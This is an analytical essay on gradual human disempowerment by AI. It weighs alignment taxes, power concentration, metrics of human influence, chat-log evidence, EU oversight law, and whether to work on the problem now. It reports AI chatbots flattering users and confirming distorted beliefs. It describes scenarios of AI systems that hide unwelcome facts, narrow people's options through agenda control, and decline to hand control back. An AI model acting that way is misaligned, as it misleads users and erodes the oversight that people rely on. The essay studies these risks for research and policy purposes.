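| One year | 47% | 35% |
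| Five years | 47% | 4% |

A careful company can survive a large one-time tax, but even a small permanent one eventually ruins it. The paper's defender expected a permanent tax even if alignment itself was solved, because developers would still have to check each new system, and anyone who skipped the checks would move faster. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small tax that recurs with every new frontier model. Greenblatt could reply that with aligned AI the checks would take less work, but people would have to check that AI first.

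#### The conservation of wisdom

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued both sides of the question. His optimistic argument was that people don't want bad things to happen, so they will ask their AI what is coming and what to do about it. His pessimistic argument, which he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", was that if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't create it.

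Suppose a factory owner wants to keep control for the next 20 years, but also wants to avoid thinking about unpleasant subjects. Her AI can't satisfy both wishes. If it keeps quiet because she prefers not to hear, it is still following her preferences, even if she ends up ruined. So a bad result doesn't prove that her AI was misaligned, though Christiano's argument against Critch seems to assume it does.

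A developer could train the AI to give more weight to the preferences people would endorse after reflection. That might work, but the wisdom would come from the developer, and the AI would be changing its users' minds on purpose. Byrnes pointed out that people who aren't yet wise would also be the ones deciding whether to build and buy such an AI. He also offered answers to these worries and said he wasn't sure what he believed.

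Kulveit had made a similar argument before. He thinks people start with a bundle of conflicting values, and that using powerful AI to extend those values could lead almost anywhere, including to terrible outcomes. He doesn't think people can assume this problem away or leave it to future AI. But he admits that today's models already extend human values a good deal, sometimes with surprisingly sane results, so people may get lucky.

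Another participant answered with Christiano's own argument about people who care little for the long term. If only 1% of people listened to good advice, the rest might lose their influence, but that 1% could still copy whatever strategy unaligned AI used, so people would keep a hundredth of the influence they might have had. This reply works for influence that each person can hold separately, but not for agreements that need nearly everybody. If half of all companies let their AI negotiate a treaty to keep human oversight and the other half think treaties are stupid, the race continues.

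### Power for a few people, or for nobody

Tom Davidson, who studies the risk that small groups will use AI to seize power, examined the paper's claims about the economy, culture and the state one at a time. He concluded that they mostly describe how a few people could gain all the power, rather than how everybody could lose it.

On the economy, he accepts that people will stop earning wages. But if AI systems don't own property, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers. And if AI systems earn more than that, governments can tax them. If AI systems earned 60% of all income and were taxed at 50%, people would still receive 70%.

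This is a good argument that some people will stay rich, but it doesn't apply to most people who now live on wages. In the United States, the poorer half of households own about 2.5% of household wealth. Davidson suggests that governments could use taxes on AI to give everybody a stake in the market and let them spend only the returns, so that their income wouldn't depend on a new political decision every year. Governments would have to do this while ordinary people still had the power to demand it.

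On culture, Davidson agrees that AI will produce most of what people read and watch, but argues that people will decide what sells if they have the money. He expects people who let AI exploit their weaknesses to do visibly badly and lose status, so that others copy those who chose better. He doesn't claim this argument is conclusive. It depends on the economic argument, since people without money have little say over what the market produces.

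Davidson accepts that governments may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. But he finds it hard to see how the people at the top would also lose power if their AI was aligned, since they would want truthful advice, could get it, and are few enough to coordinate. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

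He also thinks the paper is wrong to treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, he argues, so an aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do, and refusing to delegate to it could be a grave mistake. This is a serious challenge to any proposal that keeps people in charge for its own sake, but it applies only once somebody has shown that the AI is aligned.

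Finally, Davidson doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. If it is aligned well enough to try to improve alignment, millions of fast AI researchers could spend years on the problem, and each generation would do better than the last. If it is misaligned enough to sabotage that work, the danger is power-seeking AI. Gradual disempowerment needs something in between, which Davidson thinks may be unstable. He allows that this middle state might last if nobody could specify what people really want well enough to train AI for it.

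The difference between his conclusion and the paper's affects what a researcher should do, though it may not matter much to the hammer factory's workers, who lose their influence either way. If a few people will keep power, they have no selfish reason to stop the process, so better alignment wouldn't protect everyone else and might even help the people at the top. Antitrust law, taxation and limits on who controls the most capable systems would matter more.

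### The strongest case that alignment isn't enough

Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs such as the United States, China and the European Union, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt models for particular customers. The AI systems in this world don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned, and companies that give them more freedom do better.

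People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as that AI systems have a right to pursue their own goals, or that nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years. They prefer AI that doesn't tell them what they are losing, and they treat warnings as insults. Sensible people can still invest their money, but only by using the same flawed AI, and fewer of them want to start AI companies. Politicians and executives can't agree to stop because there are hundreds of them and they distrust one another. Their AI systems can't easily settle the matter for them, because one country's AI would have to inspect another's code and training data to verify a promise, and no country would allow that without first verifying the inspector. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of what it produces to worthless goals of its own.

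Davidson also asked whether something similar could happen after developers had solved alignment. Companies might be able to build truthful AI but choose not to, because customers prefer flattery and honest systems make the companies look bad. Executives might come to believe what their own AI tells them and get no warning either. The few people who insisted on truthful AI would keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share might be below 1%, and they would lose any vote about the future.

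Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. A society's beliefs often change because older generations die, which advanced medicine might prevent. Customers also need AI to be truthful about things they can check, and that honesty might carry over to things they can't. He thinks people would find it hard not to notice if they were about to die.

El and Zou measured small losses of honesty, which give the flattery premise a little support. But people who are losing their savings have a much stronger reason to want the truth than people reading an advertisement for a watch case.

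### Which premise each side needs

Greenblatt and Christiano's argument depends on aligned AI staying competitive despite the work of aligning and checking it. It also depends on people with power asking for unwelcome advice in time and being able to act on it. The argument is much weaker if alignment only means doing what users say they want today.

Kulveit and his co-authors need to explain why even the winners would lose power, not just show that institutions work badly, because badly run institutions still mostly transfer power from some people to others. A permanent alignment tax would be one such reason, and a lasting preference for AI that hides the problem would be another. If neither exists, Davidson's conclusion is more plausible, and the main danger is a small group of people who have aligned AI and don't need anybody else.

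Researchers can learn something about the tax before then by measuring how much performance a developer gives up to make each new model safe, how long the checks take, and whether both shrink from one model to the next. Easier ways to verify alignment would help on every view here, because they would reduce the advantage of skipping the checks and help rivals trust one another's promises, but they wouldn't give the hammer factory's workers a share of the profits.

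## Measures aimed at whole institutions

A government could give those workers a share by taxing the factory and paying them an income. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and co-authors list such taxes among the measures worth trying, but they also give state income support as an example of a remedy that can backfire. They say nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the loss of human influence, but they think people can still intervene by measuring how much influence humans have left, limiting how much AI gains, strengthening human influence, and working out how to align whole institutions with what people want.

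### Measuring human influence

Economists already track how much of GDP goes to labour. Kulveit and co-authors would also track AI's share as a separate category, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the money AI systems spend unsupervised, the share of popular culture that people still create, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would be hard to interpret. Laws were difficult to read long before AI, and a factory owner might let AI make every major decision and still be able to take those decisions back.

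In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, a US research institute, propose a more exact approach. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle a question if they agree, and it is minimal if it needs every one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

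Suppose five directors run the hammer company by majority vote. Any three can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The company then starts giving seats to AI systems:

| AI seats | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

On a five-member body that decides by majority vote, replacing one person with an AI removes six of the ten three-person majorities that people can form by themselves. If a second person is replaced, the three remaining people can still outvote the AIs, but only if they all agree.

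Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. People can also lose influence through disenfranchisement, when fewer of them take part in decisions, and through agenda control, when AI shapes the options they see. If an AI system shortlists three of forty steel suppliers, people still hold all five seats, so a count of votes would show no change. But they can choose only from the shortlist, so an auditor who treated the system as a participant would find it in all ten minimal coalitions. It is hard to know that the shortlist matters, though. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says agenda control would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded.

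The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is concentrated power, but not necessarily power held by AI, since a factory whose only owner decides everything has also reached it. An auditor would need to know who is in the coalition and whether anybody could still change that. Boudreaux thinks people might be unable to, because the AI systems might not hand control back, people would have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive.

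His warning signs, which are simpler to collect, are how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. He cares more about the trend in each than its level. A low override rate is ambiguous, because people rarely overrule either a system that is nearly always right or one they have stopped checking. Planting bad recommendations, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, would help an auditor tell the two apart. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess each new model's effect on human decision-making, much as developers now assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

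One more researcher could do a version of this in a single ministry without waiting for a treaty. She could map who can settle which decisions, plant some errors, and come back a year later. The work would succeed if it led the ministry to take a decision back, or if the ministries with the worst scores turned out to be the ones that couldn't cope when their AI systems went down.

*AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes an index of the danger AI poses to democracy in different countries, which governments could easily undermine by manipulating their scores. The index counts an indicator only where data for it exist, so a government could improve its score by no longer publishing a bad figure. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, warns that governments may themselves have an incentive to reduce human influence.

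There is also no obvious single number to aim for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that the rating involves moral judgements about which kinds of influence matter and doesn't show how influence is spread among people. A country in which one president controlled every AI system could therefore score fairly high.

### What chat logs can show

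Individuals are easier to study, because AI companies have records of their conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show any of this directly, so they mainly measured the potential for it. That potential exists when, for example, a chatbot confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against him, or writes every message that somebody sends to a romantic partner.

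Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test, since random guesses would be within one level at least half the time. The filter also wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating.

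| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | under 1% |

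At the rate in the first row, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The second and third rows probably understate the harm, because Sharma and colleagues could detect it only when users revealed it in the same conversation. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, regretted it immediately, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

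In these conversations, Claude mostly erred by agreeing too eagerly with what users already believed. It seldom invented falsehoods. Users typically asked for this agreement, and they gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. Training on those ratings would produce more of the same behaviour. Among conversations with user feedback, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may only reflect a change in who leaves feedback.

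All of this concerns individual dependence, which could be a poor guide to people's influence over society. The study's measure wouldn't detect any disempowerment if the factory's purchasing manager had accurate beliefs and acted on her own values, but lost her job to an agent and lived in a country whose government no longer needed her. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the difference, and describe the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural. They also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to perceive the world accurately or act on her values, so replacing navigation by the stars with GPS doesn't qualify.

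The two kinds of disempowerment may show up in different places. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential. Yet programmers approve nearly everything their agents propose, and at some companies they have let AI write most of the code.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how distorted conversations with AI could affect society as a whole. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less well, society's work drifts away from what people want. How much this matters depends on whether the distortions point the same way. Nudging a million users in one direction could decide an election, but the result might barely change if they were nudged in many different directions. A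 count of distorted conversations doesn't show which is happening.

A researcher could test for this by asking people to decide the same public question with and without an AI assistant and comparing the results. Researchers at other companies could also repeat the original analysis on their own users, since Sharma and colleagues published their prompts.

### Why limits are stopgaps

Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, bar AI from some kinds of work, or stop it from owning assets. They could also tax AI revenue and use the money to subsidise human participation. Kulveit and co-authors support all of these measures, but concede that they will probably serve "mostly as stopgaps". Limits usually sacrifice something valuable, and the more they sacrifice, the harder people will try to get around them. If only some countries adopt limits, people may end up with the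 least influence in the most powerful economies.

Suppose a rule costs the hammer factory $100,000 this year in lost output, and the cost doubles every year as AI improves. The fine for breaking the rule is $5 million, and inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, so the expected fine is $500,000. The factory obeys for three years, while the cost rises to $400,000. In the fourth year the cost reaches $800,000, and breaking the rule costs less than obeying it. If the government doubles the number of inspectors and they catch one offender in five, the factory obeys for one more year. Each further doubling of inspections adds another year, until inspectors catch every offender.

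Extra work on enforcement helps, but it has to grow as fast as the temptation. Douglas thinks red tape against gradual disempowerment is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". He thinks somebody needs to work out which barriers are useful and feasible, and an official who knew an industry well could help with that.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate the delay. In the simulation, human institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years if nobody acts, and within 25 to 35 years if people can formally contest AI decisions and governments reserve some attention for high-impact problems. This is weak evidence, because the estimates rest on assumptions about how institutions decay rather than on data from any institution. If they were right, the extra ten years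 or more would be very valuable, provided somebody used them to find a lasting solution.

### Oversight by law

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test of the limits of oversight rules because it requires more than a person's sign-off. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. At least two people generally have to confirm a match from a remote identification system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. This is close to Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation of a minimum human presence in the coalitions that make high-stakes decisions.

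These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, calls the postponement the most significant change for most businesses.

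The delay for stand-alone systems is 16 months. METR's time horizon would grow about 44-fold in that time if it kept doubling every 89 days, as it had since 2024. It would grow about 13-fold if it doubled every 131 days, the slower average since 2023.

One of the European Commission's reasons for the postponement was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, so the postponement doesn't prove that governments give way to competition. The same regulation also added two new bans, on AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives their starting date as 2 December 2026, a year before any of the postponed duties. This offers some support for Sahoo's main point that governments deal with visible harms before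 slow, structural ones.

Even once the duties apply, they will not cover most competitive delegation. They would cover software that the hammer factory used to rank job applicants, but not the agent that orders its steel. Under the Act, systems already on the market when the duties begin are also generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so developers have a reason to sell early.

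The fines are better designed than the one in the factory example because they grow with the company. A firm that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large firm with a one in ten chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost is 0.3% of turnover. Careful human review could easily cost more than that. Regulators can also order a company to withdraw a system, which may worry it more than the fine.

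The staggered dates would let a researcher test whether the law improves oversight. She could plant errors in stand-alone systems and in AI products before December 2027, when the duties start for stand-alone systems, and again in early 2028, when AI products still won't have to comply. If overseers of the stand-alone systems got better at catching the errors and overseers of the products didn't, that would be decent evidence that the law had changed more than paperwork. The evidence would be weaker if the two groups of systems differed a lot in other ways.

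### When one institution props up another

Kulveit and co-authors also want to strengthen people's influence directly. They suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, a requirement that AI systems produce work people can understand, AI delegates that argue for their users' interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining.

Here their other concession matters. They argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can shift the burden onto the healthy one and weaken it:

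| Problem | Attempted correction | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their wages | The state pays them an income | The state gains economic power over citizens |
| AI produces harmful culture | The state regulates what people see and read | The state controls how citizens understand the world |
| The state ignores its citizens | Citizens get more direct power over the state | Harmful shifts in culture affect the state more quickly |

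Income support is the clearest case, as in the town whose council got its money from the hammer factory's profits. Taxpayers have historically been able to demand a say in how the government spends their money. People who live on government payments lose this leverage and give the government leverage over them.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and says governments must pass it before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. It cites oil-rich states, claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and are better examples of states that can afford to be generous without being accountable.

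The shift may not always be so one-sided. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later. But the dividend then became a major issue in the 2018 election, and the winner had promised to restore it. Residents could still use their votes to defend a payment they had no secure right to. Burden shifting is therefore most dangerous where elections are already weak. Officials designing income support could reduce the danger by giving people a stake in the market, as Davidson suggests.

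AI delegates could shift the burden too. If every citizen had one, politics would depend on the companies that trained the delegates. A delegate works well if its positions match what its user decides after careful thought, but the thumbs-up ratings suggest that the most popular delegates might be the ones that flatter their users.

Douglas also wants developers to build AI that complements people, and to test how well people and AI work together as well as how well AI works alone. One commenter replied that this would probably delay full automation only slightly, and that making AI more helpful to people might speed up AI in general. Douglas agreed that full automation would probably come by default, but he thought it valuable to lengthen the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone, since people could do especially useful work then. An extra researcher could build the tests,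 and it would be a good sign if developers began competing on them, but the gain would be lost if full automation became cheaper.

### Aligning whole systems

The most ambitious remedy is to work out what it would mean for an entire society of people and AI to serve human interests. Kulveit and co-authors say nobody has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence. They call the missing research field "ecosystem alignment".

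*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains why methods for aligning a single system don't carry over to humanity as a whole. Unlike a company, which has managers and targets, humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed way to correct itself. Its goals emerge from billions of people interacting through markets and culture. Historically it has been resilient because its parts fail independently, which suggests that officials could act now to keep ministries from all relying on the same AI model. If this worked, a fault in one model would leave most of the government working, though ministries might undo it by all switching to the cheapest model.

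Douglas thinks that giving individuals more power would not be enough, because institutions also shape what people want and vote for. He would like a formal theory that could explain, for example, why the US Constitution doesn't lead to the centralisation of power. He expects developing one to be extremely hard and guesses that people may have to wait for aligned AI to help. He also warns that a successful theory might set off a scramble for power. This remedy has no method or measure of progress and might backfire, so one more researcher probably has only a small chance of helping.

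Some of the groundwork is easier. Researchers can now simulate hundreds of AI agents interacting, and could test whether groups of them can escape bad arrangements. Historians could study how the British aristocracy lost power without much bloodshed, or why oil didn't turn Norway into a rentier state. Such studies would also help answer Jedlička's complaint that writers on gradual disempowerment neglect the social side of their own theories. A good theory should be able to predict cases that weren't used to build it.

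The field is still small, and the same names recur. Four people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* supervised GideonF's project *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), on how people could lose influence even if they could switch off every AI system. Mowshowitz admired *Gradual Disempowerment* but knew of no good solutions, and all the known options seemed horrible to him.

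In May 2025 Douglas published a list of research projects and said that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. The project he most wished he had time to do himself was finding good indicators. He promised comments to the first ten people who sent him a one-page plan, and according to a later note on the post, he had received seven.

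## Working on these risks now or later

A reader of Douglas's *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* might decide not to send him a plan for either of two different reasons. She might think the problem is intractable, meaning that more work would make little difference in any year. Mowshowitz, who knows of no good solution, comes close to this view. Or she might think the problem will be easier in ten years, when people can watch it happening and have better tools. 80,000 Hours lists two similar objections separately.

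People often confuse intractable problems with problems that will be easier to solve later, because both are reasons to do something else today. Someone facing an intractable problem should drop it for good, but if the problem will be easier later, they should save money, train people, and make sure that what is at risk survives until then.

### Easier later doesn't always mean better later

Even if a problem gets easier, one more person may do more good now because fewer people are working on it. Under the logarithmic rule, where each doubling of resources solves a share s of the problem, one more person among N solves a share proportional to s/N. Waiting is better when

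$$\frac{s_{\text{later}}}{s_{\text{now}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{now}}}{N_{\text{later}}} \times (1-p) > 1$$

where p is the chance that it will be too late by then. Suppose 50 people work on gradual disempowerment now and tractability is 1%, so one more person solves about 0.029% of the problem. Later, the problem becomes ten times more tractable:

| People working on it later | Share one more person solves, if it isn't too late |
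|---|---|
| 250 | 0.058% |
| 500 | 0.029% |
| 5,000 | 0.003% |

If the field grows to 250 people, a researcher should wait to work on these risks unless the chance of being too late is above 50%. If it grows to 5,000, she should start now, even though the problem will be ten times easier later.

If AI systems eventually do the work of a million researchers, the problem is more likely to be solved, but one more person working on it then would add almost nothing. The prospect of AI help is therefore a reason for someone to leave the problem to AI, but not a reason to save her effort for later, because she would hardly help once the AI researchers arrive.

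### The exchange at Forethought's launch

Forethought is a small research group that studies how to get through a rapid transition to superintelligent AI. When it announced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, someone asked whether it would work on plans to avoid gradual disempowerment. A member of the team, apparently the philosopher and co-founder Will MacAskill, said such work was definitely in scope, although his colleagues disagreed about how valuable it would be. He gave three reasons for his own doubts. He thought people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and stop them, especially with help from advanced AI. The scenarios he found more likely seemed "alien" to him rather than particularly bad. And where the outcome would be bad, he thought it would be particularly hard to avoid.

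Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that many people did not see these scenarios coming. He thought AI safety researchers had made predictable mistakes, such as being too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competitiveness, because they ignored structural causes. He also thought foresight would not be enough, because the scenarios result from social dilemmas. He suggested that he and MacAskill might partly agree about steering. He said MacAskill seemed to be saying that the problem wouldn't be neglected and wasn't tractable, while he would say that it was neglected, "could require a lot of work to become tractable", and was important enough to deserve that work.

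#### Will people foresee it and act?

In the ten-firm game, every firm can work out in advance that they will all end up at −7, but still drops review. Krueger (2023) had already argued more generally, in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, that safety in the sense of a lower risk of human extinction is a common good, so nobody has enough incentive to pay for it.

Foresight still helps when few parties are involved. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, which was possible because a few companies made most of the gases. So MacAskill's confidence seems more reasonable for a race between laboratories than for a case where thousands of factories each stop reading their agents' orders.

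People at the top may not be able to use their foresight either. Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kulveit similarly points out that the British state still does much of its work in the King's name, although the King has little say in it. One reader objected that English kings did notice they were losing power, since Parliament beheaded one and drove out another. That is a good objection to using kings as a precedent for a quiet loss of power, but it doesn't apply to the landowners.

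Krueger also called it a fallacy to argue that if a problem is real, other people will deal with it. Whether it is a fallacy depends on what other people are doing. If thousands of competent people have started working on the problem, an extra person is less useful, but if only a few dozen have started and everybody else is relying on the argument, the argument fails because they are relying on it.

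#### Would the outcome be bad?

MacAskill thinks the likelier outcomes would be strange rather than bad. That view concerns the scale of the problem, and Krueger granted that it might be where they really differed. MacAskill has since written that in most scenarios where people lose power, they generally "feel pretty fine with it". 80,000 Hours allows that some versions could look like a utopia run by benevolent AI. In others, AI systems with no conscious experiences replace people, or fierce competition between digital agents leaves a future with little of value.

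People's feelings about the outcome would be weak evidence of whether it was good. For example, Claude's users were more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Kulveit argues that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture will affect whether people mind losing power. If nobody can tell today whether an alien future would be good, people should try to keep the ability to change their minds. That requires early work, because an arrangement is usually easiest to reverse when it is new.

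#### Can people both prevent it and be unable to steer?

The claim that people will act in time seems to contradict the claim that history is hard to steer. Seeing the process coming would help people stop it only if they could steer history.

Both claims can be true if they apply to different scenarios. People may prevent every bad outcome that anybody could prevent, leaving only those nobody could have stopped. MacAskill may have meant this, since his doubts about people's ability to steer were limited to cases where the outcome would be bad.

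Extra work is then useless only if there are no scenarios in between, where people would prevent the problem with better preparation but not without it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the problem corrects itself, a 35% chance that it is hopeless, and a 5% chance that it depends on extra work. If each doubling of work has a 10% chance of deciding the outcome in the last case, overall tractability is 0.5%. By the earlier arithmetic, one more person among 50 would then be as useful as one more among 1,000 on a problem with a tractability of 10%. So even a small chance of an in-between scenario can justify some work, if the stakes there are as high as elsewhere. MacAskill has made a similar point about AI takeover, saying that worlds where nobody can change the outcome "aren't the interesting worlds" for deciding what to do.

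The claims are also consistent if they apply to different people. Millions of voters with good AI advisers might be able to change a country's direction even though ten researchers can't. The researchers should then try to inform the voters. Krueger expects this to be fairly easy because he thinks many people will find gradual disempowerment more believable than other stories of AI catastrophe. He also thinks talking about it could create political will.

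MacAskill said that the more plausible someone finds these scenarios, the more they should want a single project to build advanced AI, perhaps run by several countries, instead of competition between many companies and governments. He was very unsure about this. But a single project is much easier to set up before competitors have built their own systems, so waiting to see whether gradual disempowerment happens would mostly rule it out.

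#### Work that makes a problem tractable

Krueger's claim that the problem may need a lot of work before it becomes tractable is hard to test, because early researchers would have little to show for their efforts whether the claim were true or the problem were hopeless. Duvenaud, another co-author of the paper, admits that gradual disempowerment is "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than work on AI that might suddenly turn against people. Early work can also do damage. One person sympathetic to the topic warned that an influx of people with a mostly utilitarian outlook could distort the discussion, even if each of them was reasonable.

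One sign that a field is becoming tractable is that small projects lead to more ambitious ones. Since the exchange, RAND has produced a formal model of who can settle a decision, and researchers have analyzed 1.5 million chatbot conversations. Neither project has yet led to a tested remedy. This is more progress than we would expect if nobody knew where to start, but it falls far short of showing that the problem can be solved.

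MacAskill and Krueger may now disagree fairly little about what the next person should work on. MacAskill's later essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* includes gradual disempowerment in a list of causes and argues for spreading people and money more widely across them, though not equally. In February 2026 he asked 16 people at a meeting on existential security where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. They ranked extreme concentration of human power first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. How to govern a world with advanced AI tied for third with AI's effect on people's reasoning and coordination. Gradual disempowerment wasn't a separate option, and MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably skewed.

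### Davidson's argument for waiting

Tom Davidson, another co-founder of Forethought, makes a more detailed case for postponing the work. He calls his notes "very rough", and he wrote them after a couple of days with the paper. His argument has five premises:

1. People may notice an AI takeover or a coup only when it is too late, and powerful AI systems or people will resist any attempt to stop it. Work on those risks is therefore urgent.
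2. Gradual disempowerment happens more slowly, so people will understand it much better once it begins and can respond more effectively than they could today.
3. Powerful AI will be able to help, because this scenario usually involves mildly misaligned AI and not deliberate sabotage.
4. If everybody were about to lose everything, everybody would have an enormous incentive to prevent it.
5. The scenario needs AI that is somewhat misaligned but not power-seeking, and this state probably won't last.

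The first premise is plausible and could justify giving takeover risk priority even if the others fail. But it isn't enough to determine how many people should work on each risk, and far more already work on alignment.

#### Slow harm can have an early deadline

A harm can grow slowly and still leave little time to prevent it. The hammer factory might start with 20 people who can judge steel and lose three a year because nobody trains for the job any more. If it takes five experienced people to train a new group, the owner has five years to act, since only two are left in the sixth. The purchasing agent may keep choosing excellent steel during this time, and the first serious failure might not come until the tenth year. By then the owner would understand the problem much better, as Davidson predicts, but would no longer be able to fix it.

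80,000 Hours describes a similar trap for boards. Directors who tried to change course against their AI's advice might see the share price collapse because the AI's strategy was far better. A critic who found many of the paper's feedback loops unlikely still agreed that if people lost the conditions that now keep them in charge, the loops would make those conditions hard to restore.

Gradual change may also be fast by a government's standards. MacAskill imagines a century of events squeezed into ten years while people still make decisions at their usual speed. In this scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts a little over a day. Robert Kennedy, who helped manage the real crisis, thought the Americans would probably have acted much more aggressively if they had had 24 hours instead of 13 days.

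#### The institutions that would respond may be weaker

A late response would rely on courts, unions, elections and tax offices that may have lost influence by then. The earlier model of resistance shows how much this matters, in the version where people can win decisions back only by using the influence they still have. AI again takes 10% of people's share each year. People push back at a rate of 5% at first, then see the danger and triple the rate to 15%.

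| Year in which people triple their effort | Share of decisions they still control | Further years needed to get back to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 7 |
| 40 | 7% | 48 |
| 60 | 3% | 72 |

Waiting until year 40 instead of year 20 adds about 40 years to the recovery, on top of the 20 years of delay. This assumes that people can still triple their effort when they control only 7% of decisions, which seems optimistic.

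The result depends entirely on the assumption that people's ability to resist comes from the influence they still have. If they could win back 15% of lost decisions each year however weak they had become, they could go from controlling no decisions to controlling a quarter of them in about two years. Davidson's case for waiting would then be strong. Votes may work a little like this, since a citizen who has lost her job still has one vote, but strikes don't, since she no longer has work to stop.

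#### Some people will want to keep the new arrangement

Davidson's claim that people would have incentives to stop gradual disempowerment is strongest when everybody is about to lose everything. But for a long time before that, many people would be getting richer while losing influence, and they would have reasons to resist changing course. In Davidson's own strongest version of the disempowerment story, the elites don't expect to die, so they have only weak selfish reasons to stop the process.

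One of the paper's co-authors replied to him that a person might knowingly accept a deal in which she is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI can do as it pleases. The more people accept such a deal, the harder it is to refuse, because anyone who wants influence later must stay competitive now. He added that people who would all gain from cooperating may still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

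Attempts to share the profits could add to this resistance. In 2025 another co-author pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Letting ordinary investors buy shares in such companies would give more people an income from AI, but also a reason to vote against any limit that would lower the share price.

#### AI would help with the diagnosis

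If people wait for AI to help, they will also rely on it to tell them whether anything is wrong. Duvenaud expects that people will know AI systems are biased but that, as with Wikipedia, AI will still be the most trustworthy source for almost everybody. That would usually be fine, but it would be a problem if the bias concerned AI's own influence, because most people would have no better source to check it against.

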